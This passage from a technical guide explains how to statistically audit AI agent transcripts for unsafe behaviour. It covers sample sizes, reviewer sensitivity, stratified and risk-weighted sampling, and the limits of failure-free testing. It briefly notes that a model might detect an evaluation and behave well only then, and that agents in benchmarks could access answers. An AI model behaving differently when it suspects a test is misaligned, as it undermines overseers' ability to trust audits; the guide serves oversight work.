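All three plans protect equally well against passing a bad model. A very good model is more likely to pass under the larger plans, but the gain is smaller for a model whose rate is half the limit. To give that model about an 82% chance of passing, the auditor would need roughly 1,940 reviews and an acceptance number of 12. With 300 reviews and a 1% limit, a failed audit is therefore weak evidence that the model exceeds the limit. The auditor should report that the audit did not establish the claim, and give the interval.

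The auditor has to choose the plan before starting. Switching to the 473-review plan after finding one failure in the first 299 reviews gives a bad model a second chance to pass. If the auditor allows this switch, a model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

An acceptance number also gives every failure the same weight. If the one allowed failure is an agent attacking a real organization, the developer should investigate it and perhaps delay the release, even though the model passed the audit. Acceptance numbers work better for frequent, minor failures, which are more like the factory defects they were designed for.

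### Reviewers who miss failures

A careful review can miss an unsafe item, especially in a transcript of tens of thousands of words. If the review catches a share *s* of unsafe items (its sensitivity), then a random item is both unsafe and caught with probability *p* × *s*. Replacing *p* by *ps* in the zero-failure formula gives

(1 − *ps*)^*n* = 0.05.

For a 5% limit, the number of clean reviews needed rises from 59 to 74 at a sensitivity of 80%, and to 119 at 50%. Mohl and colleagues used this adjustment to get their figure of about 75 reviews when planning their study of benchmark flaws. For a 1% limit, the auditor needs 373 clean reviews at 80% and 598 at 50%. In the running example, 300 clean reviews with a sensitivity of 80% rule out rates above 1.24%, rather than 0.99%.

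Auditors rarely know their reviewers' sensitivity. They can estimate it by adding known unsafe transcripts to the review pile without telling the reviewers. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted transcripts, their estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the lower 95% bound is only 60%. Using 60% rather than 80% raises the number of clean reviews needed for a 5% limit to 99. The claim then depends on two bounds, each of which can be wrong 5% of the time, so its guaranteed confidence is 90%.

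Planted transcripts can also be too easy to catch. When Mohl and colleagues created transcripts in which a model had access to the answers, the model often gave little sign of having seen them. Their scanners almost always caught the versions in which the model had been told to reveal its access, but those were less realistic. Human reviewers who catch every obvious plant may still miss subtler failures. If no reviewer would recognize some type of failure, reading more transcripts won't reveal it.

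The adjusted formula assumes that reviewers never call a safe item unsafe. Mohl and colleagues justify this by having people check each apparent violation. Without that check, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm in 53% of 75-transcript audits of a perfectly safe model. Checking every alarm is practical because there should be few of them.

### Small benchmarks

The formulas so far assume an infinite population. If the population is small and the claim is only about the items in it, the auditor can review fewer items, because each review also leaves one fewer item unknown.

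Take a benchmark of 500 items and a limit of 1%, or 5 unsafe items. A sample of 225 will be clean only if all 5 are among the 275 items that the auditor didn't review. The probability of this is

275/500 × 274/499 × 273/498 × 272/497 × 271/496 ≈ 4.95%.

With 224 reviews it would be just over 5%, so the auditor needs 225 clean reviews instead of 299. The same calculation gives 296 for the population of 20,000 transcripts, so the correction makes little difference there.

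A general correction for margins of error replaces the sample size *n* with *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*), where *N* is the population size. In a population of 500, it reduces the 385 reviews needed for a 5-point margin to 218. But it should not be used for a zero-failure plan. It would reduce 299 reviews to 188, and if 5 of the 500 items were unsafe, a sample of 188 would miss all 5 of them 9% of the time.

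Proving that a population has no unsafe items takes nearly a full review. If only one item in a population of 500 is unsafe, the auditor has to review 475 items for a 95% chance of finding it.

The smaller number supports only a claim about these 500 recorded items. A claim about all tasks of this kind, or about new runs of the same 500, still needs 299 clean reviews. Most safety claims are this broad, and an auditor who uses the correction for them will overstate the evidence.

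### The limits of failure-free testing

Lowering the limit tenfold requires ten times as many clean reviews. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 clean reviews, or 330 years of one person's work. Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, started from the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft should suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They asked what an observer could conclude from a period of testing without failure. If the failure rate is constant and the observer has no prior knowledge of it, then after *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

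*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To have a 50% chance of surviving the next billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years.

With a uniform prior on the unsafe rate, an auditor who reviews 300 of the 20,000 transcripts and finds them all safe should assign a probability of only 301/20,001, or about 1.5%, to the remaining 19,700 all being safe. But the same 300 reviews are good evidence that the unsafe rate is below 1%.

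That same year, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion with classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take an expected 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce that to 114 years, but they thought cost would rarely allow more than ten. A single failure would also be too little data for a reliable estimate.

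The problem remains even if developers repair faults as they appear. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system whose developers fixed it after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures surface early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. A repair can also introduce new faults, which only further testing will reveal. Similarly, a developer who retrains a model after a failed audit cannot count the earlier clean reviews towards the next audit, because they were reviews of a different model.

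*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level but recognizes that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

However, the limit on what a test can establish depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who credited them with a universal limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. By then, computers were fast enough to simulate far more testing than in 1993, so the doubt shifted to whether the program that judged each result could be trusted. AI auditors are in a similar position. A developer can generate another million transcripts fairly cheaply, but someone or something still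 has to decide which are unsafe.

### Kaur's evidential ceiling

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI safety benchmarks. It defines an evaluation's *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between two hypotheses about a model, given a fixed testing budget. Kaur is affiliated with APIsec Research Labs, which appears to be part of the security-testing vendor APIsec. Such a company would benefit from her conclusion that skilled attack campaigns can be worth far more than large benchmarks. The mathematics is elementary, as she says, so readers can check it.

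Her elevated-risk hypothesis gives the model a harm rate of *p*. Under her acceptable-risk hypothesis, the rate is a fraction *r* of that, usually half. If *n* independent tests find no harm, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]^*n*.

Λ₀ is the probability of a clean result under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk. Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by Λ₀ gives the updated odds, so a clean result barely changes the odds when Λ₀ is close to 1.

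For the running example, compare an unsafe rate of 1% with one of 0.5%. After 300 clean reviews, Λ₀ is 0.22, so the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of 4.5. An auditor who thought the two rates equally likely now gives the higher one a probability of 18%. If the comparison is between 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.86 and the probability only falls from 50% to 46%. Kaur gives the number of clean tests needed for larger changes:

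| Reduction in the odds of elevated risk | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test suites she examined has 2,100 items. She concludes that such suites can support useful claims about harms that occur around 1% of the time, but are far too small for very rare ones. Even if 100,000 tests find no harm, that result cannot halve the odds if the rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

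These figures depend on comparing a 1% rate with an acceptable rate of 0.5%. If the acceptable rate were 0.1%, the same 300 clean reviews would reduce the odds of a 1% rate by a factor of 15. A bad model is easier to tell from a very good one than from one that is slightly better, so a report that gives a likelihood ratio has to state both rates.

Kaur also finds that, in a benchmark of 520 prompts, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output for distinguishing a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% rate. Both results favor the lower rate, because a 1% rate should produce about five harmful outputs. If the lower rate is still half the higher one, a single harmful output favors the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%. Below 0.13%, it is stronger evidence than a clean result, and the difference grows as the harm becomes rarer.

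Comparing two models takes even more data. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model. A developer could therefore have enough clean reviews to rule out a 1% harm rate but too few to show that the new model is safer than the old one.

### Does a strong prior get around the ceiling?

The ceiling limits how much a test can change someone's belief, but that person may already be confident for other reasons. Suppose a Bayesian auditor starts with good reason to see only a 1% chance that a model's unsafe rate is 0.01% rather than 0.005%. After 300 clean reviews, that chance falls only to 0.99%. The auditor is confident in the lower rate, and may be right, but almost none of that confidence comes from the reviews.

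Kaur's own rule for deciding how much evidence is enough allows for this. A decision-maker who considers an unsafe release *L* times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and whose prior odds of elevated risk are *O*₀, needs a clean result with a likelihood ratio of at most

τ = 1/(*L* × *O*₀).

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01 and 915 clean tests are required at a 1% rate. If the prior odds are 1 to 50, τ is 0.5 and 138 tests are enough. At 1 to 100, τ is 1 and the decision-maker can release the model without testing it. The claim that benchmarks cannot certify very rare harms is therefore too strong if it means that nobody could reasonably approve such a model, but it holds if it means that the benchmark cannot supply most of the evidence.

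That evidence must then come from the prior, which somebody has to justify. Littlewood and Strigini, who prefer Bayesian methods, insist that a strong prior needs a scientific foundation. They consider a development method that has succeeded on all *n* of its earlier projects. If we initially know nothing about the method, the probability that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five successes give 86%, and reaching 99% takes 98 successes. Few AI developers could point to 98 comparable earlier models known to be as safe as the claim requires. Proofs about the system, or a design that makes the failure physically impossible, might justify a stronger prior, but the auditor should then examine those arguments as well as the transcripts.

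An auditor may also be unable to state a complete prior. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considers a collection of priors and works out the lowest probability of future failure-free operation that any of them would give. The same approach works in the running example if the auditor will only commit to being 90% sure that the unsafe rate is at most 0.1%. After 300 clean reviews, every prior consistent with that statement gives a probability of at least 99.3% that the rate is at most 1%. But the reviews don't raise the guaranteed probability that the rate is at most 0.1%, which stays at 90%, because the remaining belief could sit just above 0.1%, where 300 clean reviews are almost as likely as they are at 0.1%.

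### What counts as an independent test

Kaur's formula requires approximately independent tests. Prompts written from a shared template provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. The problem is more serious if the model detects that it is being evaluated and behaves well for that reason. A thousand clean results could then all have that one cause, and they would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it does not detect a test. Kaur argues that a shared cause of this kind limits the total evidence, however many prompts the evaluator adds.

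The ceiling also depends on the test. In a benchmark, the evaluator fixes the prompts beforehand and waits for a failure. In an adaptive campaign, an expert attacks the model, studies its responses and tries again. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would succeed against 90% of elevated-risk models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds of elevated risk drop by a factor of nine. That is about the same drop as after 4,400 prompts without a failure, if elevated-risk models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. She chose the campaign's success rates for illustration, and real ones are difficult to measure because the evaluator would have to try the campaign on models known to have the dangerous behavior and on others known to be acceptable.

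A campaign of 100 attempts counts as one test, because each attempt builds on the last. A second independent test requires someone else to start from scratch. If a campaign would succeed almost as often against acceptable models as against unacceptable ones, say 85% of the time, even five independent failures to break the model provide less evidence than one failure of the campaign that better distinguishes the two.

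## Choosing which items to review

The calculations so far assume that every transcript is equally likely to be reviewed. When failures are rare, most of the review budget then goes to safe transcripts. At an unsafe rate of 0.8%, a random sample of 300 contains two or three failures on average. An auditor who has some idea where the failures are, perhaps from an automated judge, can use that information to choose items.

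| Method | How the auditor chooses | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Gives every item the same chance | A rate or upper bound for the population |
| Stratified | Divides items into groups (strata) before review and draws at random from each | The same, plus a rate for each well-sampled stratum |
| Risk-weighted | Gives each item its own chance, higher for riskier items | A rate or upper bound for the population, usually with more failures to study |
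| Purposive | Picks items by judgment | Examples of failures and a minimum count, but no rate |

An auditor can combine purposive and random selection. Suppose the auditor first reads 40 suspicious transcripts and finds 15 unsafe, then draws 260 at random from the other 19,960 and finds 1 unsafe. The auditor has read the whole stratum of 40, so its 15 failures count once each. The one failure in the random sample represents 19,960/260, or about 77, transcripts. The estimated total is therefore about 92 unsafe transcripts. This works only if the auditor fixes the list of 40 before drawing the random sample.

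*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which sorts funding records into research and other spending, included all of the 71 largest research grants and commitments and sampled the other records. The equivalent in a safety audit would be to review every transcript in which an agent appears to have contacted a real person.

### Dividing each finding by its inclusion probability

Suppose an automated judge flags 400 of the 20,000 transcripts. The auditor reviews 150 flagged transcripts and finds 60 unsafe (40%), and reviews 150 unflagged ones and finds none unsafe. The plain average is 60 out of 300, or 20%. This is far too high as an estimate of the overall unsafe rate, because all the unsafe transcripts came from the flagged group, which is half of the sample but only 2% of the population.

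The standard correction, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952, divides each finding by the item's inclusion probability:

estimated number of unsafe items = Σ *yᵢ*/*πᵢ*

The sum runs over the reviewed items, where *yᵢ* is 1 if item *i* is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and *πᵢ* is the item's inclusion probability. Dividing the sum by the population size gives the estimated unsafe rate. Here each flagged transcript had a 150/400 chance of selection, so each failure among them represents 2.67 transcripts. The estimate is 60 × 2.67 = 160 unsafe transcripts, or 0.8%.

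This works because, over many repeated draws, an unsafe item with inclusion probability *π* enters a share *π* of the samples and adds 1/*π* to the total each time. Its average contribution is *π* × 1/*π* = 1, so the estimate averages out to the true number of unsafe items. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

An item with an inclusion probability of zero never enters the sample, so if it is unsafe, the audit's estimate leaves it out. Weighting cannot correct this, and the auditor cannot detect the omission from the reviewed items. An auditor who reviews only the 300 transcripts with the highest risk scores gives the other 19,700 a probability of zero. The same thing can happen by accident if a judge fails to score very long or corrupted transcripts and the auditor's program ranks missing scores last. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, 391 texts had no positive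 sampling size and could not be selected, so the sample supports no claim about them.

Each transcript's probability of selection also has to be known. A reviewer who browses the list and opens whatever looks interesting may give every transcript some chance of selection, but nobody can say what that chance was. It is safest to have a program draw the sample and record the probabilities as it does so. For example, *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), on software that removes racial information from documents used in charging decisions, gave each document under 250 words a 3.84% chance of review and each longer one a 0.715% chance. The expected sample was 80 short documents and 20 long ones, and the actual sample had 78 and 25. An error found in a short document therefore stands for about 26 documents, and one found in a long document for about 140.

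Weighting can change a published result considerably. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do. It oversampled skills with bundled scripts and rare types of flaw. In the raw sample, 38.7% of skills were vulnerable, but weighting reduced this to 27.3%. An automated scan of the full set gave 26.1%, which supports the weighted estimate, although the scan also makes errors.

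### Three ways to spend 300 reviews

The auditor could also review 60 flagged and 240 unflagged transcripts, or ignore the flags and draw 300 at random. Suppose that under either stratified plan, 40% of the reviewed flagged transcripts and none of the reviewed unflagged ones are unsafe, and that the random sample contains two unsafe transcripts.

| | 150 flagged, 150 unflagged | 60 flagged, 240 unflagged | 300 at random |
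|---|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 60 | 24 | 2 |
| Estimated unsafe rate | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 95% upper confidence bound | about 3.4% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Transcripts represented by one unflagged failure | 131 | 82 | 67 |

For the stratified plans, the auditor calculates a 97.5% Clopper-Pearson upper bound for each group, converts it to a number of transcripts, and adds the two numbers. With 150 reviews in each group, the bounds are 48.3% of flagged transcripts (193) and 2.43% of unflagged transcripts (476), for a total of about 670 out of 20,000. Each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so both hold at least 95% of the time. The sum is conservative because it can still hold when one bound is too low, if the other is high enough to make up for it.

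Most of the 3.4% therefore comes from transcripts in which reviewers found nothing wrong. Moving 90 reviews from flagged to unflagged transcripts loosens the bound for the flagged group but reduces the total, because the unflagged group is 49 times as large. A random sample puts even more of the reviews in the unflagged group, about 294 on average.

The random sample's advantage is partly luck, though. If the true rate is 0.8%, about 43% of such samples will contain three or more failures. Three failures would give a bound of 2.6%, the same as the 60-plus-240 plan, and four would give 3.0%. Adding two separate bounds instead of calculating one also causes some of the gap.

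The stratified plans have a different weakness, which is that a single transcript can change the estimate substantially. If the auditor found one failure among the 150 unflagged transcripts, it would stand for about 131 transcripts. The estimate would rise from 160 to 291 unsafe transcripts, and the upper bound from 3.4% to about 4.6%. A reviewer who mislabeled one of those safe transcripts as unsafe would have the same effect. A second reviewer should therefore check any failure with a large weight, and the auditor should publish the weight alongside the failure.

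When reviewers find no failures among the sampled unflagged items, the usual margin-of-error formula does not work, just as it did not for zero counts in the previous section. For the 150-plus-150 plan, it would give an interval of about 0.7% to 0.9%. The problem is easier to overlook here because the whole sample contains 60 failures.

The choice depends on what the developer needs. Sixty failures are much more useful than two for working out what went wrong, but they add little if the report only has to state an upper bound. The 60-plus-240 plan is a sensible compromise in this example because it finds 12 times as many failures as the random sample, with an upper bound only half a percentage point higher.

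### Dividing reviews among strata

Sampling theory gives a more systematic way to divide the budget when the goal is a precise estimate. Let stratum *h* contain *N_h* items, of which the auditor reviews *n_h*. If a share *p_h* is unsafe, the standard deviation of the verdicts within the stratum is *S_h* = √(*p_h*(1 − *p_h*)). Apart from a small correction when the auditor reviews much of a stratum, the variance of the estimated number of unsafe items is

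Σ *N_h*² *S_h*²/*n_h*.

One more review in stratum *h* reduces the variance of the estimated total by about *N_h*²*S_h*²/*n_h*². The auditor can improve the estimate by moving a review from a stratum where this reduction is smaller to one where it is larger. The best allocation makes the reductions equal across strata, which happens when *n_h* is proportional to *N_h* × *S_h*. *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces this rule, known as *Neyman allocation*, to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

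If a review in stratum *h* costs *c_h*, the auditor should equalize the reduction per hour or per dollar instead. Then *n_h* is proportional to

*N_h* × *S_h*/√*c_h*.

A stratum whose reviews cost four times as much therefore gets half as many reviews as it otherwise would, relative to the others.

In the running example, *N* × *S* for the flagged transcripts is 400 × 0.49 = 196. For the unflagged ones, it depends on how many failures the judge has missed:

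| Unsafe share of unflagged transcripts | Unsafe transcripts missed by the judge | Best division of 300 reviews (flagged, unflagged) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 | 150, 150 |
| 0.16% | 31 | 60, 240 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 37, 263 |
| 2% | 392 | 20, 280 |

An equal division is best only if the judge has missed almost nothing. If it has missed 31 failures, the estimated number of unsafe transcripts has a standard deviation of 57 under the 60-plus-240 plan, 66 under the equal plan and 112 with a random sample. In that case, the 60-plus-240 plan estimates the rate as precisely as nearly 1,200 random reviews would, even though its upper bound in the previous comparison was slightly worse than the random sample's. If the judge has missed 392 failures, the equal plan is less precise than a random sample.

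The best split between flagged and unflagged transcripts also depends on how long each takes to review. Suppose 31 failures are missing, and that a flagged transcript takes four hours to review, because a second person has to confirm each failure, while an unflagged one takes two. With 600 hours, the best plan is to review 39 flagged and 222 unflagged transcripts.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, measured how much a poor division of reviews among groups can increase an audit's error. They used 8,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, grouped a model's responses by its stated confidence, and simulated 5,000 audits at each of five sample sizes. With 200 reviews, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of reviews, 2.46 points when reviews were divided in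 proportion to group size, and 2.41 points with Neyman allocation. A simple random sample of 200, without stratifying, would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Equal division did worse than this because it assigned too many reviews to confidence levels that the model rarely reported.

The difference between proportional and Neyman allocation was negligible in that test. Proportional allocation is the safer default when the auditor knows little about the strata, because the auditor needs only their sizes. Neyman allocation has a larger advantage when unsafe rates differ greatly between strata, as they do between flagged and unflagged transcripts.

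However, Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation of the verdicts, which is unknown before the review. An auditor could estimate it from a small pilot, but a pilot of 30 unflagged transcripts will probably contain no failures. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula assigns no further reviews to the unflagged transcripts, which make up 98% of the population. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) notes that earlier work found allocation failed severely in this way when pilots were too small. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to each stratum's pilot results. With 30 clean reviews, this gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 32, and the formula would assign about 284 of 300 reviews to the unflagged transcripts. This estimate overstates the risk in that stratum, but that is the safer error for a claim about the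 whole population.

Auditors can also guess the variation without reviewing any items. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), researchers had a substitute model answer each question ten times and used its uncertainty to form strata and divide the budget. A wrong guess makes the sample less efficient, but the weighted estimate remains unbiased as long as each stratum gets some reviews. Auditors who want to reallocate the budget as verdicts come in need additional safeguards, which a later section covers.

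### What makes a useful stratum

Strata help when their unsafe rates differ, so a judge's verdict is an obvious basis for them, even if the judge is inaccurate on average. In a test on 568 conversations with AI agents, described in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a Claude model's verdicts implied that about 65.5% posed a security risk, while experts put the figure at 52.5%. Reporting the judge's rate would give an error of 13 points, but using the same verdicts only to sort conversations into strata would introduce no bias. The researchers instead stratified by the five areas of application, such as finance and programming, and used the judge's scores in the estimate itself, a method that the next section explains.

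A yes-or-no flag discards some information. *Counting Under Disagreement* asked three language models to classify each text and used their votes to sort the texts into six strata, from those all three called research to those all three said were not. Texts on which the models disagree are natural candidates for extra reviews, because their true status varies most.

Auditors may also want to put uncertain verdicts in their own stratum. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, the automated check was inconclusive for 1,203 of 12,847 suspicious skills. When the researchers examined 50 of these by hand, 22 were vulnerable, 19 were not, and expert annotators disagreed about the other 9. If an auditor had put all the uncertain cases in the unflagged stratum, each vulnerable one sampled would have had a very large weight.

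### Mohl and colleagues' stratified reviews

In their study of benchmark flaws, Mohl and colleagues wanted to measure how many violations their scanners missed in agent transcripts. Because they expected few violations, they divided each benchmark's transcripts into flagged and unflagged groups and aimed to review 25 from each, or the whole group if it had fewer. They then weighted each reviewed transcript by the size of its group divided by the number reviewed in that group.

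Their 742 reviews cover four kinds of flaw. The table shows how the scanner based on GPT-5.4 performed:

| Flaw | Reviews | Confirmed violations | Caught by scanner | Weighted sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model could get at the answers | 333 | 62 | 52 | 0.70 (0.58 to 0.84) |
| Unclear answer format | 163 | 20 | 14 | 0.25 (0.13 to 0.51) |
| Answers easy to guess | 79 | 19 | 18 | 0.93 (0.80 to 1.00) |
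| Broken tools | 167 | 10 | 9 | 0.74 (0.42 to 1.00) |

The second row shows why the weights matter. The scanner caught 14 of the 20 confirmed violations, or 70%, but its weighted sensitivity was only 25%, so the average missed violation must have carried about seven times the weight of the average caught one. The six misses came mostly from large groups in which the team had reviewed only a few transcripts.

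Weighting also reversed a comparison between scanners. A second scanner, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught 12 of the same 20 violations, fewer than the GPT-5.4 scanner, but its weighted sensitivity was higher, at 45%. The intervals overlap (27% to 70% for the Sonnet scanner), so the study doesn't establish which scanner is better.

The team aimed for about 100 confirmed violations, enough to keep the margin of error for sensitivity to about 10 percentage points even for a scanner that catches only half of all violations. It fell short, confirming at most 62 for any flaw. For broken tools it confirmed 10, and the resulting sensitivity interval of 0.42 to 1.00 is consistent with a scanner that misses more than half of all violations or one that misses none.

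Favoring flagged transcripts helped only moderately. The published error rates imply that about 13% of the transcripts gave the model access to the answers and about 7% had an unclear answer format. At those rates, random samples of the same size would have contained roughly 42 violations of the first kind and 11 of the second, while the team found 62 and 20. The gain was limited partly because the scanners raised many false alarms. They flagged almost every transcript from a cybersecurity benchmark as giving improper access to answers, probably because looking for hidden information is part of the task, so the flags were almost useless for choosing which of that benchmark's transcripts to review.

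Estimating a violation rate also takes more reviews when reviewers miss violations. The team calculated how many reviews are needed to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points when it is below 10%, and to within half its value when it is higher. This takes 147 reviews if reviewers catch 95% of violations, 177 if they catch 80% and 292 if they catch 50%.

Reviewing equal numbers of flagged and unflagged items is probably a poor choice for an auditor who mainly wants to know what the judge misses. Most of the violations found are in the flagged group, but most of the uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity comes from the few found in the unflagged group.

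### Turning risk scores into selection probabilities

Many judges produce a score for each item, which allows the auditor to set the inclusion probabilities more finely than with two groups. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two approaches. They divide the items into strata and give each stratum reviews in proportion to its size. Within a stratum, they draw items with probabilities proportional to

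score^α,

then weight the findings to undo the unequal selection. The exponent α controls how strongly the scores matter. If one item's score is 100 times another's, it is 100 times as likely to be drawn when α is 1, 10 times when α is 0.5, and about 3 times when α is 0.25. At α = 0, the scores have no effect.

The two Amazon researchers tested this on six classifiers whose errors they already knew, so they could simulate the same audit hundreds of times. On handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.99%, 100 reviews chosen this way had about one-ninth the mean squared error of 100 random reviews, making them as accurate as about 900 random reviews. Almost all of the gain came from the scores, since stratification alone was no better than random sampling. On a private company dataset with an error rate of 0.44%, 500 reviews were as accurate as about 3,200 random ones.

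The gains were much smaller elsewhere. For a credit-default classifier that was wrong 19% of the time, random sampling would have needed 1.4 times as many reviews to match the combined method. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling by score alone was slightly worse than random sampling, but adding strata brought the gain to a factor of 1.65. Adding strata can also reduce the gain, as it did on another set of digits, where the factor fell from 3.4 with score-based sampling alone to 2.2 with strata.

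AI auditors should expect less than the ninefold gain. The researchers chose the published settings from a larger set of trials, whereas an auditor has to choose α before seeing any verdicts. A classifier's uncertainty may also predict the classifier's mistakes better than a judge's score predicts unsafe behavior, especially if the behavior is so subtle that the judge misses it.

Low scores create another risk. If a transcript has a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection and turns out to be unsafe, it stands for 5,000 transcripts in the estimate, a quarter of the population. The auditor can prevent this by setting a minimum chance of selection. For example, drawing 200 of the 300 reviews at random gives every transcript at least a 1% chance, so no single failure can stand for more than 100 transcripts. The auditor can then use the scores to choose the other 100 reviews.

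### A production system at Pinterest

Pinterest, a platform for sharing images, uses risk-weighted sampling to estimate how much of what its users see breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which had been running daily for more than a year. It gives each piece of content a selection weight of

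*C*^ν × (*s*^γ + ε),

where *C* is the number of views that day and *s* is a risk score from the company's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control the influence of views and scores, and the small constant ε keeps the weight above zero however low the score is. If content has no score yet, the system fills in a value such as the day's median, so new posts still have a chance of selection.

To draw the sample, the system generates a random number *U* between 0 and 1 for each item, calculates −ln(*U*)/*w*, where *w* is the item's weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with larger weights are more likely to have small results. The system can process a stream without knowing its length in advance. If τ is the largest result kept, an item's inclusion probability is approximately 1 − *e*^(−*w*τ). In the running example, giving flagged transcripts a weight of 10 and the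 others a weight of 1 would produce inclusion probabilities of about 12% and 1.3%.

Across three policy areas, selecting items by risk score as well as views raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8, compared with selecting by views alone. Precision can improve much less than the number of violations found. In the running example, the 150-plus-150 plan finds 30 times as many failures as the random sample, but if the judge has missed 31 failures, the plan reduces the standard deviation of the estimate by only about 40%. Dobi and colleagues found narrower confidence intervals in a simulation with a violation rate of 0.5%, but they keep the platform's actual rates confidential, so outsiders cannot check the gain in precision on the platform itself.

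The system also monitors the *effective sample size*, the number of independent, randomly chosen reviews that would give the same precision. Its formula is

(Σ *aᵢ*)²/Σ *aᵢ*²,

where *aᵢ* is the item's number of views divided by its selection probability. In an audit that counts every transcript equally, *aᵢ* is simply the transcript's weight, 1/*πᵢ*. The formula gives 156 for the 150-plus-150 plan and about 250 for the 60-plus-240 plan. This is only a rough guide, because it measures how uneven the weights are and ignores any benefit from concentrating reviews where failures are common. By the earlier calculation, the second plan could be worth nearly 1,200 random reviews. A very low value is still a useful warning that a few items dominate the estimate.

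If the risk scores deteriorate, the intervals should widen, but the estimates should stay unbiased. Whenever the team updates the scoring model, it tests this by comparing estimates from the old and new scores. An AI auditor could run the same test with scores from two judges. If the estimates differed by more than chance would explain, the likely cause would be a mistake in the sampling probabilities or the weighting.

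### Rare subgroups

An auditor may learn almost nothing about a small part of the population from a random sample that is large enough for the whole. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 transcripts involve medical records. A random sample of 300 will contain three of them on average, and about 1 sample in 20 will contain none. If the sample contains three and all are safe, the auditor can only rule out an unsafe rate above 63% for this group.

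The solution is to make the medical-records transcripts a stratum and decide in advance how many of them to review. By the zero-failure formula, 59 reviews with no failures rule out a failure rate of 5% or higher. That leaves 241 reviews for the other 19,800 transcripts, which widens their margin of error by about 11%, a small loss of precision in exchange for a usable claim about medical records.

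The budget can't support many such claims. Ten subgroups would need 590 reviews, nearly twice the total. With 30 reviews each, the auditor could only rule out rates above about 9.5% in each group, even if every review was clean. The auditor therefore has to choose the groups that matter most, perhaps those where failures would cause more harm. *ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026), which develops tests of whether a substitute dataset supports a claim about the original population, requires researchers to register subgroup claims separately before the audit and warns that small groups often remain unresolved. Pinterest can break down one daily sample by country or content age, but it labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area.

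Sampling the same number of items from each group makes the groups easier to compare, but the auditor then has to weight the results before making any claim about the population.

*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real long-term conversations, tests models on messages that require memory of earlier conversation. Its proportional sample contained only 40 such messages, so the benchmark includes 364 more, chosen because they required memory. The paper calculates rates for the whole body of messages only from the proportional sample and uses the added messages to make comparisons among memory-dependent messages more precise.

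The researchers also found that they could not predict from a message and its immediate surroundings whether it needed memory. Safety auditors will face the same difficulty with strata such as transcripts in which the model suspected a test, because they can't identify those transcripts without examining them. A quick screen of all 20,000 can help, but it will miss some. The auditor then needs to also sample the transcripts that the screen rejected, or limit the claim to the ones it selected.

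## Combining automated judgments with careful reviews

In the stratified plans, the auditor used the automated judge only to choose which transcripts to review. The auditor can also use the judge's scores for the thousands of transcripts that nobody will read in the estimate itself. If done well, this can improve the estimate as much as hundreds of extra careful reviews would, but a poor method can more than double the estimated unsafe rate.

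### Correcting the raw flag rate

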